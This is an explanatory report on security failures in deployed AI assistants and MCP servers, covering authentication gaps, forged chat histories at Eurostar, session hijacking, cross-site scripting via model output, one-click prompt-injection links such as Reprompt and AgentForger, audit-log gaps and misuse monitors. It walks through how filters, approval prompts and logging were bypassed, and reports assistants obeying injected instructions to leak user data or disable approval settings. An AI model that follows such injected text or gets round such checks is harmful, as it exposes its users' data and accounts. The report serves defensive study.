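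Researchers scanned the internet in 2026 to measure how MCP servers handle authentication. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* asked each server for its list of tools but never ran any of them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines. It sent each address the protocol's opening message and examined how the servers that answered correctly handled authentication. A manual check of 100 of those servers found only one that was not an MCP server.

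For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) gathered addresses from eleven sources on four days in July and also tested how the tools behaved. *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, a post on Aleinikov's personal blog (2026), gives newer figures from a directory called AllMCPs.

| Source | Date | Servers counted | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | 11,379 listed at least one tool |
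| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 3,233 (41%) had no authentication |
| Padilla | 21 July 2026 | 464 | 106 (23%) required no credential to call a tool |
| Padilla | July 2026, four scans | 414 | 380 (92%) did not use OAuth |
| Aleinikov | 2 December 2026 | 8,774 | 53% had no authentication |

The 92% is the easiest figure to misread, because a server without OAuth may still require an API key or another fixed secret. Padilla's count of servers that required no credential is much lower. Padilla also excluded servers that rejected every test message, some of which may have been the best protected. The Censys figure has a different limitation, because a server can show its tools to anyone and still require a credential to run them.

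The remaining estimates range from 23% to 53%, but they cover different groups of servers, so they do not show a trend. The servers in operation also change quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 42% were gone three days later. Padilla worked alone and advises other researchers to repeat the study.

The total number of exposed servers has probably grown. In 2025, Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* counted 1,862, while Censys had found over 21,000 by 6 May 2026. Part of the difference must come from better detection, since Censys began looking for these servers only on 24 April and its count rose by more than two-thirds in the eight days after 28 April.

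An open server is not necessarily a security problem. One that gives weather forecasts, for example, may not need to authenticate callers. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was connected to a company's customer records. The company had intended it for internal use, but anyone who found it could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

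Judging by the names of the tools, Censys found 1,056 services that offered direct access to databases, 145 that handled email or other notifications, and 43 that managed customer contacts or sales. About 90 had tools whose names suggest they run commands on the machine. Some of these may be decoys. One server seemed to expose a company's API keys, but Censys thinks someone probably set it up to attract attackers or as a test.

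Attackers appear to be looking for MCP servers. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) studied 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran none and found that someone was systematically searching it for them.

A server that uses OAuth can still fail to verify who is asking. After a user signs in, an OAuth login service sends a one-time code to a callback address, and the program at that address exchanges the code for an access token. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. On 114 of them, anyone could register a program with any callback address. An attacker could register their own address and send a victim a login link. If the victim approved the login, the service would send the code to the attacker.

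These 119 servers are not a fair sample of the 2,428 with OAuth. The researchers could test only servers that let new programs register automatically, and they had to leave out 316 because of strict company access controls.

Padilla attributes much of the problem to defaults, because the usual tools for creating an MCP server leave out authentication unless the developer adds it. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes an IBM bulletin, published on 28 October 2026, about a bad default that persisted in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. Langflow had automatic login turned on by default, so a stranger could get a session with full administrator rights by sending one request. Earlier fixes had made the access tokens expire sooner, but Langflow still issued them to anyone who asked.

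### Repairs

The simplest fix for open endpoints and tool servers is to have them refuse every caller by default, unless someone deliberately makes them public. Each of Lilli's 22 open endpoints would then have required a separate decision to make it public. Padilla recommends the same default for MCP, with OAuth turned on for any server that accepts connections over the internet. For servers that already use OAuth, Zhou and colleagues recommend accepting only approved callback addresses and showing users where the login service will send the code.

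Each customer needs its own secret for each integration, so that a leak exposes one connection instead of every customer's. ServiceNow changed its secret, which shut out anyone who knew the old one, but AppOmni warns that companies may have built the same weakness into their own integrations. Separate secrets can also be stolen, as the Drift thefts showed, so the platform still has to check the person behind the message.

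The platform should require a second factor when it links an outside account to one of its own. An attacker who knows an administrator's email address would then also need the administrator's phone or security key. AppOmni says that this alone would have stopped the ServiceNow attack at the impersonation stage. It recommends authenticator apps over text messages, because criminals can take over a phone number. In ServiceNow, a script links the accounts, and changing the setting has no effect unless that script contains the code to request and verify the second factor.

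An attacker can misuse a link that was genuine when it was created, for instance by taking over the employee's Slack account. Sensitive actions therefore need fresh proof of identity. Before an assistant creates an administrator, changes a contact address or pays a refund, the platform can ask the account holder to approve that specific action on a previously registered device. The platform must send this request outside the conversation. ServiceNow's agent paused twice at the right points to ask a question, and if the platform had sent those questions to the real administrator's phone, Costello could not have answered them.

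Such checks take time, and people who see too many of them start approving without reading, so they work best when a company keeps them for actions that would be costly or hard to undo. An unattended assistant has nobody to ask, but a company can limit what its credentials allow. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes just-in-time access, in which the system grants permission for one task and withdraws it when the task is done. A thief who copied the assistant's credentials between tasks would then gain no access.

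## Session handling: keeping conversations and logins separate

A login proves who someone is at one moment, but the chat that follows may run to dozens of messages, and the session has to tie each one to the same person and conversation. The conversation history must therefore be genuine and belong to the person using it. A logged-in session also needs protection from text from other sources, since an assistant's answer or a link in an email can set off actions the user never asked for.

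### Why the browser often holds the conversation

HTTP, the protocol that browsers use for most requests, keeps no record of earlier messages, and neither does the model. Three of the website plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined avoided this limit by using WebSocket, a connection that stays open for the whole chat. The eight that stored the chat history in the visitor's browser did not check whether it had been changed when the browser sent it back.

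Storing the conversation history in the visitor's browser saves the operator from running a database for it. But visitors can edit anything their browsers send, so a visitor who wants to falsify the history can change it before it reaches the server.

### Eurostar's chatbot

Eurostar's chatbot had a safeguard against this, but it covered only the newest part of the chat history. Ross Donald of the security testing firm Pen Test Partners found the gap while testing under Eurostar's disclosure programme, through which outsiders can report flaws. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) gives a detailed account.

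The browser sent the whole conversation with every new message. A filter checked the new message for disallowed content. If the message passed, the server gave it a cryptographic signature, a code computed from the message and a secret key. If someone changes the message, the code no longer matches, and nobody can compute a new one without the key. However, the server checked only the signature on the latest message.

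Suppose a visitor asks about luggage, then bicycles, then wifi, and the filter checks and approves each question only when it arrives. Before sending the wifi question, the visitor changes the stored luggage question into a request that the filter would have refused. The server checks the wifi question, approves it and passes all three messages to the model. The filter never examines the altered message, which appears in the model's input as an ordinary part of the conversation.

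Donald used this method to get the system prompt and the name of the underlying model. The system prompt told the model to write its answers in HTML, the language of web pages, so that they could include links to help articles. The chat window displayed whatever HTML the model produced, and Donald could make the model produce HTML he chose.

### What a signature has to cover

Checking all the signatures would have exposed the altered luggage question, but signing each message's text separately still lets a visitor drop a message, change the order, or relabel a question as something the assistant said. None of these changes alters a message's text, so the signatures would still match. A stronger design is to sign the whole conversation at once, including its identifier and the order and role of each message.

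| Change made in the browser | Check on the latest message only | Separate check on each message's text | One check on the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording an earlier message | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Presenting a visitor's message as the assistant's | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Removing or reordering earlier messages | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Adding a signed message from another conversation | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
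| Sending an older, genuine version of the conversation | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

In the three-question example, the stronger design would work as follows:

1. After answering the luggage question, the server signs the conversation's identifier together with the question and the answer, each with its role and position. It sends this signature to the browser.
2. When the bicycle question arrives, the browser also returns the history and the signature. The server recomputes the signature from the history it has just received. If the two match, it filters the new question, obtains an answer and signs the longer history.
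3. When the wifi question arrives, the server repeats the check on both earlier turns. If the visitor has edited the luggage question, the signatures differ, and the server rejects the request before the model reads any of it.

The signature has to cover the assistant's answers too. Otherwise a visitor could forge an answer in which the assistant has already agreed to something, and the model might continue as if it had.

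Even signing the entire chat history does not stop a visitor from going back to an earlier point in the chat, because the older history and its signature are both genuine. To prevent that, the server has to store at least the number of the latest turn. It may be simpler for the server to store the whole history. The browser then sends only the new message and the conversation's identifier, so the visitor has no earlier text to edit.

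Microsoft (2025) recommends either approach for commercial systems. Researchers quoted by SecurityWeek say that Copilot and ChatGPT are not vulnerable to forged histories because both keep the conversation on their servers. That moves the risk to the stored history. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) lists several ways an attacker might alter it, such as breaking into the database or writing to a memory that several agents share. CodeWall reported write access to the database behind McKinsey's Lilli, which held millions of chat messages. That access would have been enough to alter stored conversations.

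Both repairs prove only that the history matches what the server recorded. A visitor can still type a malicious request as the newest message, and if the filter misses it, the server will sign or store it like any other.

### Whether the Eurostar findings mattered

According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar says the chatbot was never connected to customer accounts or internal systems, and that customers' information stayed behind a login. On the blog mldangelo, Promptfoo co-founder D'Angelo goes further and argues that most of what Pen Test Partners reported was not a vulnerability.

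D'Angelo uses the word for cases where someone crosses a security boundary and causes demonstrable harm, for example by reading another user's data. By that standard, getting past the filter achieved little. The chatbot had no tools or privileged access, so an attacker could only make it produce different text, which is possible with any language model. The system prompt was not especially sensitive either, since Anthropic and xAI publish their own.

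D'Angelo takes the unfiltered HTML more seriously and says Eurostar needed to fix it. The unfiltered HTML could have led to cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in another user's browser as part of a trusted page. The code can read what the page shows and send requests in the user's name. But Donald had shown only that the HTML appeared in his own chat window. Specialists call this self-XSS, and HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, does not accept it unless it affects other accounts. Hackaday's *Great trains not so great AI chatbot security* (2026) also notes that Donald could target only himself and reached no other customer's data.

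The critics are right about the severity of the Eurostar flaws as they stood, and Donald seems to agree. D'Angelo quotes him as saying they "weren't desperately serious". Donald was concerned about what would happen once such a chatbot handled bookings or personal details.

That concern is reasonable because the missing conditions are ordinary product features. D'Angelo's examples are support staff reading the transcripts, users sharing conversations, and the software saving a chat and showing it again in someone else's session. A company can add any of these without changing the code that displays the answers, much as Tymshare made its compiler dangerous by giving it one more permission.

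teiss' *Taking over AI chatbots* describes an earlier case in which code injected into a small chatbot plugin at first ran only for the person who had sent it. Testers then got the code into the chat logs that the site's administrator reads. The case shows that this is possible, but the plugin had only about 30 active installations, so it is little evidence of how common the problem is.

A larger example is Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that researchers found a way to steal session cookies by combining prompt injection with cross-site scripting. A session cookie is data that the browser sends with each request to show that the user has logged in, so anyone who copies it can act as that user. Lenovo fixed the flaw four months before Pen Test Partners published.

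The Eurostar repairs are the same whichever side is right. D'Angelo endorses the advice to check inputs, make decisions on the server and stop displaying model output as raw HTML. A chatbot can still offer links to help articles if the model only names the article and ordinary code builds the link from an approved list.

It is less clear how thoroughly Eurostar applied this advice. Donald's first report, in June, went unanswered for weeks. When a colleague followed up through LinkedIn, Eurostar said it had no record of the report and once suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but also reports that Donald did not know whether Eurostar had "fully fixed every issue".

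### Whose conversation it is

A server that stores conversations gives each one an identifier, which the browser sends with every message. The identifier should be too long and random to guess. The server should also check ownership by comparing the account that started the conversation with the account now requesting it. An anonymous visitor has no account, so the server has to tie the conversation to a random value it stored in the visitor's browser.

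Eurostar's chatbot used long identifiers in a standard format, but the server also accepted values like "1" or "hello". Donald thought an attacker might combine this with the HTML flaw to plant code in a conversation that another visitor would later load. He did not test this, and D'Angelo points out that testing access to other people's chats would have been outside the permitted scope. The attack's success would have depended on how Eurostar stored and reloaded chats, which nobody outside the company has established.

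Predictable session identifiers led to a working attack on a tool server. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes a flaw in oatpp-mcp, software for building MCP servers. An assistant opens one connection to such a server to receive answers. The server replies with an address that contains a session identifier, and the assistant sends its requests to that address. The server uses the identifier to determine which open connection should get the answer.

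The identifier oatpp-mcp gave each session was the memory address of that session's data. Programs often reuse memory, so a new session may well get the same identifier as one that has just ended. An attacker could open and close many sessions, record their identifiers and wait for the server to give one of them to another user. If the attacker then sent a request with that identifier, the server processed it as the other user's and sent the response over that user's connection.

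An attacker could insert answers into someone else's session but could not read the answers meant for that person. In JFrog's demonstration, a user asks Anthropic's assistant Claude for an image-processing software package. The attacker makes the server return the name of a different package, and Claude recommends it and discards the genuine answer. A developer who followed the recommendation could install malicious code.

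Most assistants accept only answers that carry an expected number. But they tend to count up from a low number, so the attacker could send many answers with low numbers until one matched. The attacker also needed network access to the server, and the server had to be using this way of sending answers. JFrog rates the flaw as medium, 6.8 out of 10.

The fix is to generate session identifiers with at least 128 bits of randomness, which makes them practically impossible to guess. JFrog also advises that assistants number their requests unpredictably, reject any response whose number does not match, and let sessions expire. JFrog's formal notice, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), listed no mitigation for oatpp-mcp itself when it was published in October 2025.

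Random session identifiers are hard to guess, but they still leak through browser histories, server logs and forwarded links. A server can guard against misuse of a leaked identifier by requiring every request to also carry the access token of the user who opened the session, so that the identifier alone is not enough to use the session.

### From a chat message to an administrator's account

Without an ownership check, self-XSS can become an attack on other people. The security company Quarkslab found such a case in a client's live system during a red-team exercise, an authorised attack that mimics a real intruder's. To protect the client, Quarkslab demonstrates the attack on an imitation of the system, a medical assistant. The imitation uses a different model because the original is no longer available. Outsiders can therefore follow how the attack works but cannot check the original attack.

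The team started with an ordinary user's account. Since the system did not limit how many messages a user could send, the team ran a large set of test prompts and looked for odd replies. In one reply, the model repeated an image link that the prompt had asked for, and the chat window loaded the image. To steal data, an attacker could get a victim to paste in a prompt that makes the model add medical details to the image's address. The victim's browser would then send those details to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image.

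The team next got the model to repeat a piece of code, and the browser ran it. The site lacked a proper content security policy, which might have prevented this. The server sends this set of rules with a page to limit what code the browser may run and where it may load code from. However, the code ran only in the team's own conversation, as in the Eurostar case.

Two other weaknesses widened its reach. The site kept each user's login token in a cookie without the usual protective settings, including HttpOnly, which stops code in a page from reading a cookie. Each conversation also had a predictable address, and the server never checked who owned the conversation. Any logged-in user with the address could therefore open it, even though the site offered no button for sharing conversations.

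An attacker could therefore plant the code in their own conversation and send an administrator a link to that conversation. When the administrator opened it, the code would run in their browser, read the login token and send it to the attacker, who could then use the site as the administrator. Quarkslab reports that in the real exercise, one click by an administrator was enough to take over the whole platform.

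Quarkslab considers the most important fix to be encoding every model answer before displaying it, which Salesforce also advises. Quarkslab also recommends a strict content security policy and proper authorisation checks on shared conversations.

Quarkslab's order of priority makes sense because encoding the answer stops the code from running at all, while the other measures stop only parts of the attack. An ownership check would keep ordinary users out of each other's chats, which matters in itself for medical conversations. But administrators may have good reason to open a conversation that someone has flagged, and without encoding, the code would still run when they did. HttpOnly would keep the code from copying the token, but the code could still send requests from the administrator's browser, which attaches the cookie automatically.

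### A payment reference that became code

In Quarkslab's attack, the victim had to open a link. *Banking AI XSS* (2026), by the security firm Positive Security, describes a flaw that a customer might have triggered just by asking about recent payments. The firm found it in the assistant of its own business bank, which it does not name. The assistant could look up transactions and take actions such as adding a payee.

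A researcher asked a bank's assistant to add a payee whose name contained HTML, and the chat window treated the name as part of the page. A filter blocked the best-known way of running code from such a name but not a rarer one. Within two minutes of first using the assistant, the researcher had code running in the bank's web application. A longer version of the code loaded a script from an outside server, fetched the user's email address from the bank's systems and sent it out.

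The script accessed only the email address, but it ran with the customer's login and could send any request that the customer's browser could. The bank had no content security policy to stop it. Positive Security says that only the requirement for a second factor kept such a script from taking money out of the account.

So far the researcher had attacked only his own session. To reach another customer, he had to deliver the text by a route open to outsiders. Positive Security tried two such routes.

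One was a PDF invoice in which the researchers had put instructions and code in white text on a white background, so a person would not notice them but the model would read them. The code ran when the user uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee from it.

The other was the reference line of a bank transfer. European transfers in euros limit this line to 140 characters and forbid the angle brackets that HTML needs. On an ordinary banking page, these rules make such an attack very unlikely. The researchers got round them by replacing the forbidden characters with permitted ones and asking the model to change them back. They split the text across two transfers of one cent each. The text was harmless when the payment system checked it and became code only when the model later rewrote it.

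The evidence for the transfer attack is weaker than for the invoice. In the firm's video, the user's own request repeats some of the instructions, because the researchers did not want to send too many test payments through a live banking system. The video shows that the model could rebuild code from payment references, but not that the references alone would have been enough.

Anyone who could send a company an invoice or one cent could put text into its assistant's input. The bank at first classified the flaw as "scoped only to your user" and concluded that nobody could use it against other customers. This is the usual reasoning about self-XSS, but it holds only when nobody except the customer can supply the input. The bank accepted that others could supply it after Positive Security explained the problem. An attacker may also have been able to reach the bank's own staff, since the software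 automatically forwarded one of the test conversations to a human agent. The researchers did not test whether the code would have run on the agent's screen.

Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026. The bank acknowledged the report on the afternoon of 15 July, after a reminder, and said two and a half hours later that it had fixed the problem. A quick retest suggested that the software now encodes every answer from the assistant. Unlike the restrictions on payment references, encoding happens after the model produces its answer, so it covers anything the model may have assembled from harmless-looking pieces. Hidden instructions can still reach the model, which could still try to act on them.

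### Links that act when someone clicks them

A link can also carry an outsider's text into a logged-in session. Web addresses can include parameters, which are values the page reads when it loads, and some assistants have a parameter that fills in the chat box. If the page also sends that text automatically, whoever wrote the link can submit a message in the session of anyone who clicks it.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes such an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The link led to Microsoft's real website, so a user who checked the address would have seen nothing suspicious. After the click, Copilot carried out the attacker's prompt in the user's session. The prompt contained instructions to fetch an address on the attacker's server and include information about the user in that address.

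Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from such addresses, but only on the first request. The researchers told Copilot to do everything twice, and it sent the data on the second attempt. Eurostar had a similar gap, because its server checked only the last of many messages.

The attacker's server could answer each request with a new instruction. In Varonis's demonstration, successive instructions sought the user's name, their location and a summary of their latest conversation. Inspecting the link would not have revealed what the attacker meant to take, because most of the instructions came later. The exchange continued even after the user closed the Copilot tab, because the session stayed valid.

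Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, was not affected. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Varonis, which sells data protection, advises developers to treat any text from a link as untrusted and to apply their safeguards at every step.

A similar fault in the same product took longer to fix. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a second, undocumented parameter that made Copilot Personal run a link's prompt immediately. Varonis told Microsoft about it in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026. Varonis knows of no real attack that used it. Varonis' earlier account says the ordinary parameter also made Copilot run the prompt immediately, but the later one says it only fills in the box and the user still has to press Enter. Microsoft may have changed this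 between the two accounts, but Varonis doesn't say so.

The pattern extends beyond Microsoft. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that a link could feed instructions to Rovo, Atlassian's workplace assistant, without warning the user. Atlassian has fixed the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

### A link that built an agent

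Zenity Labs' *AgentForger part 1 ChatGPT cross site agent forgery* describes a link that created a new agent under the attacker's control, whereas the links in the Copilot attacks made an existing assistant leak data. The attack targeted ChatGPT's Workspace Agents feature, which lets employees build agents by describing them in ordinary language. These agents can run on a schedule and use services that the employee has already connected to ChatGPT, such as Outlook or Slack.

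The page for building agents accepted an opening instruction from the link and submitted it automatically. The attack worked if the person who clicked was logged in to ChatGPT, had access to Workspace Agents and had connected at least one service. In Zenity's test, the software then did the following without any further action by the user:

- It created an agent and attached the services that the user had connected earlier. No new request for permission appeared, because the user had already given it.
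- It changed the approval setting for Outlook from "Always ask" to "Never ask".
- It published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes.
- It started a preview, which ran the agent for real on the user's accounts.

On each run, the agent looked in the employee's inbox for emails from the attacker, followed the instructions in them and emailed back the results. The employee had to click only once for the agent to keep running, whether or not they opened ChatGPT again.

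Zenity compares this to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a malicious page or link causes a victim's browser to send a request to a site where the victim is logged in. The site carries out the request because the login is valid. Websites commonly guard against this by putting a secret random value, which other sites cannot read, in their own pages and refusing requests that lack it. That defence alone would probably not have stopped AgentForger, because the link opened ChatGPT's real page, which submitted the instruction itself and could have included the secret value.

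The page had no evidence that the user wanted to send the instruction. A safe design may let a link fill in the box, but it sends nothing until the user presses a button. This still relies on people reading what they send, and a long prompt may hide its harmful part well below the first lines. For actions with lasting effects, such as publishing an agent, the software should also show a separate confirmation that states what will happen.

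OpenAI removed the parameter on 8 June 2026, four days after Zenity reported the problem, according to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026). TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that there was no sign of abuse. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, says that every organisation using Workspace Agents with connected services was exposed until 8 June, although an attacker would still have needed an employee to click.

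Removing the parameter blocked the attack through the link. According to Zenity Labs, the attack also worked because the instruction that built the agent could turn off its approval requests. Zenity does not report a change to this. If an attacker found another way to get text to the agent builder, the approval setting might again offer no protection. A safer design would keep such settings out of the conversation, on a page where only the logged-in user can change them by hand.

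After attacks like these, responders have to end the user's session and also find and delete any agents, schedules and stored memories that the attacker left behind. A scheduled agent can keep running without the user, and CoSnitch included a way to write instructions into Copilot's permanent memory, where they survived a password change and the cancellation of every open session.

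## Monitoring: recording what the assistant does and noticing misuse

Responders can find a hidden agent or schedule only if a record shows it exists. Monitoring involves three separate jobs. Recording means writing an event down, attribution means tying it to the right person, and detection means a person or program notices something wrong.

An organisation can record what happened and still fail to notice misuse or identify who was responsible. After the Salesloft Drift thefts, Cloudflare's staff could reconstruct the attack from their logs, but they had not noticed it until their suppliers told them. In ServiceNow's case, the conversation log would have shown an impostor's messages under the administrator's name.

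### What one tool call should leave behind

For the question "Where is my order?", a useful record of the tool call would look something like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for the order lookup | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Customer ID, verified by one-time password | On whose behalf did the assistant act? |
| Conversation | Session identifier and message number | Which messages led to the call? |
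| Source of the instruction | Typed by the customer | Did the request come from the user or from something the model read? |
| Tool | Order lookup, run under the service account | What did the software do? |
| Data touched | Order number and the ID of its owner | Whose information did it open? |
| Result | One order returned | Did the call succeed, and if not, which rule stopped it? |

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) would also log the permissions in force at the time of the call and the outcome of each policy check. The log should include refusals too. A visitor who tries forty order numbers and is refused each time learns little about anyone's orders, but the shop would want to know about the attempts.

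Microsoft publishes an example record from Copilot Studio for a question about the weather in Seattle. It contains the person's name and network address, the conversation, the tool, the details sent to the tool and a field for the result. It has no field for the passage of text that prompted the call. This omission hardly matters for a weather question, but if an assistant reads an employee's mail and then forwards a contract, an investigator needs to know whether the employee asked for that or the instruction came from a stranger's email.

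Microsoft lists a flag in Copilot's audit log that marks a file or email in which its software detected prompt injection, and another that marks a user's attempt to get around the model's restrictions. Both flags depend on detection, so if the software misses an injection, the log entry looks like any other.

### Why the connected system may see only the assistant

The shop's order database has its own log, but the assistant uses a shared service account, so the log shows only that this account read an order at a certain time. If ten customers were chatting in that minute, an investigator has to match the entry with the assistant's records. This is much easier if the tool sends the conversation's identifier with each request and both systems store it.

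Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry a valid credential but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They consider these calls more dangerous than calls with no credential, because they look legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability. This overstates the finding, because an organisation that can trace actions in nine of its ten systems also falls outside the 28%.

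Giving each assistant its own identity helps monitoring only if the logs show which identities belong to assistants. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a preview feature, provides such identities, but Microsoft states in its list of known issues that the audit logs do not distinguish agents from other identities. An agent appears as a "service principal", the general category for programs, or as a user if it has a user account. Administrators have to look up the ID to find out whether it belongs to an agent. Copilot Studio agents also do not yet use these identities when they connect to tools.

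Even a complete chain of names cannot show that an employee intended a particular action. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a signed token can prove only that the holder of the employee's key delegated the task from which the model derived the action. An employee who asks an assistant to tidy up old customer records may not have agreed to each deletion.

### File reads missing from Copilot's log

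No one can attribute an action that the software never logged. In July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, which sells security training and monitoring, noticed gaps in Microsoft's audit log while testing a feature that relies on it. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without logging that it had opened the file.

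Whether the entry appeared depended on how Copilot presented its answer, which a user could influence with an ordinary request. An employee about to join a competitor, or an outsider with a stolen account, could have used Copilot to go through files without leaving the usual trace. Pistachio does not report that the fault gave users access to files they were forbidden to read.

Korman reported the fault on 4 July, and Microsoft completed the repair on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but did not give it a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It first said this was because customers had nothing to install, and later because the rating was below "critical". On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers.

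An automatic repair protects customers from then on, but it doesn't help a customer decide whether last year's log is good enough for an investigation or a court case. The period in doubt is also long. Heise's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, a founder of Zenity, drew attention to the logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year before the repair.

The number of missing entries is unknown. Korman writes that the log is probably wrong at any organisation with Copilot licences, but this is a guess based on how easily the fault occurred. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* lists only one report of the case, Korman's own.

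The link between the form of the answer and the log suggests that the software built the log entry from the finished answer. In a sounder design, the code that opens the file would write the entry before passing the contents to the model, so that nothing the model writes afterwards could affect the record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* makes the general point that audit evidence is "produced or lost" in the code around the model.

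The extra work need not slow an assistant noticeably. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for software that checks each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record. A common way to make records tamper-evident is to include in each one a code computed from the previous record, so that the codes no longer match if someone later changes or deletes a record. This would not have revealed the Copilot fault, because the codes still match when the software never writes an entry.

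### Changes to the assistant itself

A log of conversations is of limited use if someone can switch it off unseen. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes tests of whether Microsoft recorded changes to agents built in Copilot Studio. The researchers created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched the audit log. Four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation described as logged were missing:

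- changing the agent's login requirement
- changing the settings for its detailed activity log, which includes conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version

Together, these gaps could have hidden a whole attack. The attacker would first have needed an account with permission to edit an agent. They could then have removed the login requirement, turned off the conversation log, published the agent and questioned it from outside as an anonymous visitor. Microsoft's standard record of Copilot conversations would not have captured this either, because it requires a logged-in user. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, presents this attack as a possibility and reports no real case.

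Datadog reported the gaps on 2 September 2025. Microsoft rated them "important" and repaired them by 5 October, and a retest that month found all four kinds of log entry. In November, the entries recording changes to the login requirement and to the activity log were missing again, and those are the two changes an attacker would most want to hide. Microsoft said in December that it was working on another fix. By January one of the two kinds of entry was appearing some of the time, and on 2 March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. The companies still disagreed when Datadog published its account eight days later.

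The retest shows why a single check is not enough. An organisation can repeat Datadog's method on its own systems by making a harmless change, waiting, and looking for the log entry.

### What Microsoft says it does not record

Some gaps are in the documentation. Copilot Studio sends activity data to Agent 365, Microsoft's service for overseeing agents, and Microsoft states several limits on this data:

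- It covers only sessions in which the user has logged in.
- It leaves out agents that serve more than one customer organisation.
- It leaves out agents whose names are longer than 42 characters.
- It cuts off long answers, tool inputs and tool results.

The limit to logged-in sessions matters most for public chatbots, because an anonymous visitor is the outsider most likely to attack one, and this service records nothing of that visitor's conversation. The limit on names is odder, and an administrator could easily break it without knowing. Data can also reach a security product without being visible there. According to a Microsoft troubleshooting page, the company's security product, Defender, shows no agent activity unless someone in the organisation has one of two particular licences.

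Microsoft's separate audit log excludes some channels, which the page does not name, requires users to have a Microsoft 365 licence, and is not available to organisations in the US government's FedRAMP programme. Microsoft is unusually open about these limits, and other vendors' products may have similar ones. A security team that sees no suspicious entries still has to check whether its logs cover the assistant.

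### Noticing in time

Few organisations have the staff to read every conversation, so they usually rely on a monitor, a second program that scores the assistant's actions and raises an alarm. Researchers often judge monitors by whether they flag a harmful conversation at all. This can make monitors look more effective than they are, because an alarm may come after data has already left, when nobody can retrieve it.

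Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, therefore also measured when the alarm came. They gave credit only if the alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completed the attack. In one of their examples, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. Most studies would count an alarm at message 71 as a detection, even though it would come too late to help the victims.

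The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. In some transcripts, the user split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and in others a tool result contained a prompt injection. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 at separating harmful from harmless transcripts on split tasks and 0.99 on injections, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on injections. In an injection case the user has asked for nothing wrong, so the evidence is mainly in what the agent does next.

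All the monitors did poorly at raising the alarm at the right moment on split tasks. Injections left even less time to react, with a median of two messages between the start and end of the harm. The test also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which could mean 1,000 false alarms a day at a shop with 10,000 daily chats. A language model wrote much of the material, including the simulated tool results for the split tasks, so the scores may not carry over to real traffic.

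### Attacks spread over many sessions

An attacker can also spread an attack across several conversations. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives an example with six sessions. The attacker asks an assistant which data sources it can reach, then asks it to describe some configuration files. In later sessions, the attacker has it read one of the files, summarise it and convert the summary into another format. In the last session, the assistant sends the result to an outside address. A support engineer might do any one of the early steps, and a monitor that starts afresh with every session cannot connect them.

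There is some evidence that models themselves are easier to mislead when a harmful task is split up. *Magnet* (2026) compared the same harmful tasks delivered in one message, over several messages and over several sessions. Among the attacks that failed, refusals became less common as the tasks were more spread out. Results varied widely by model, and splitting the task made no meaningful difference for some.

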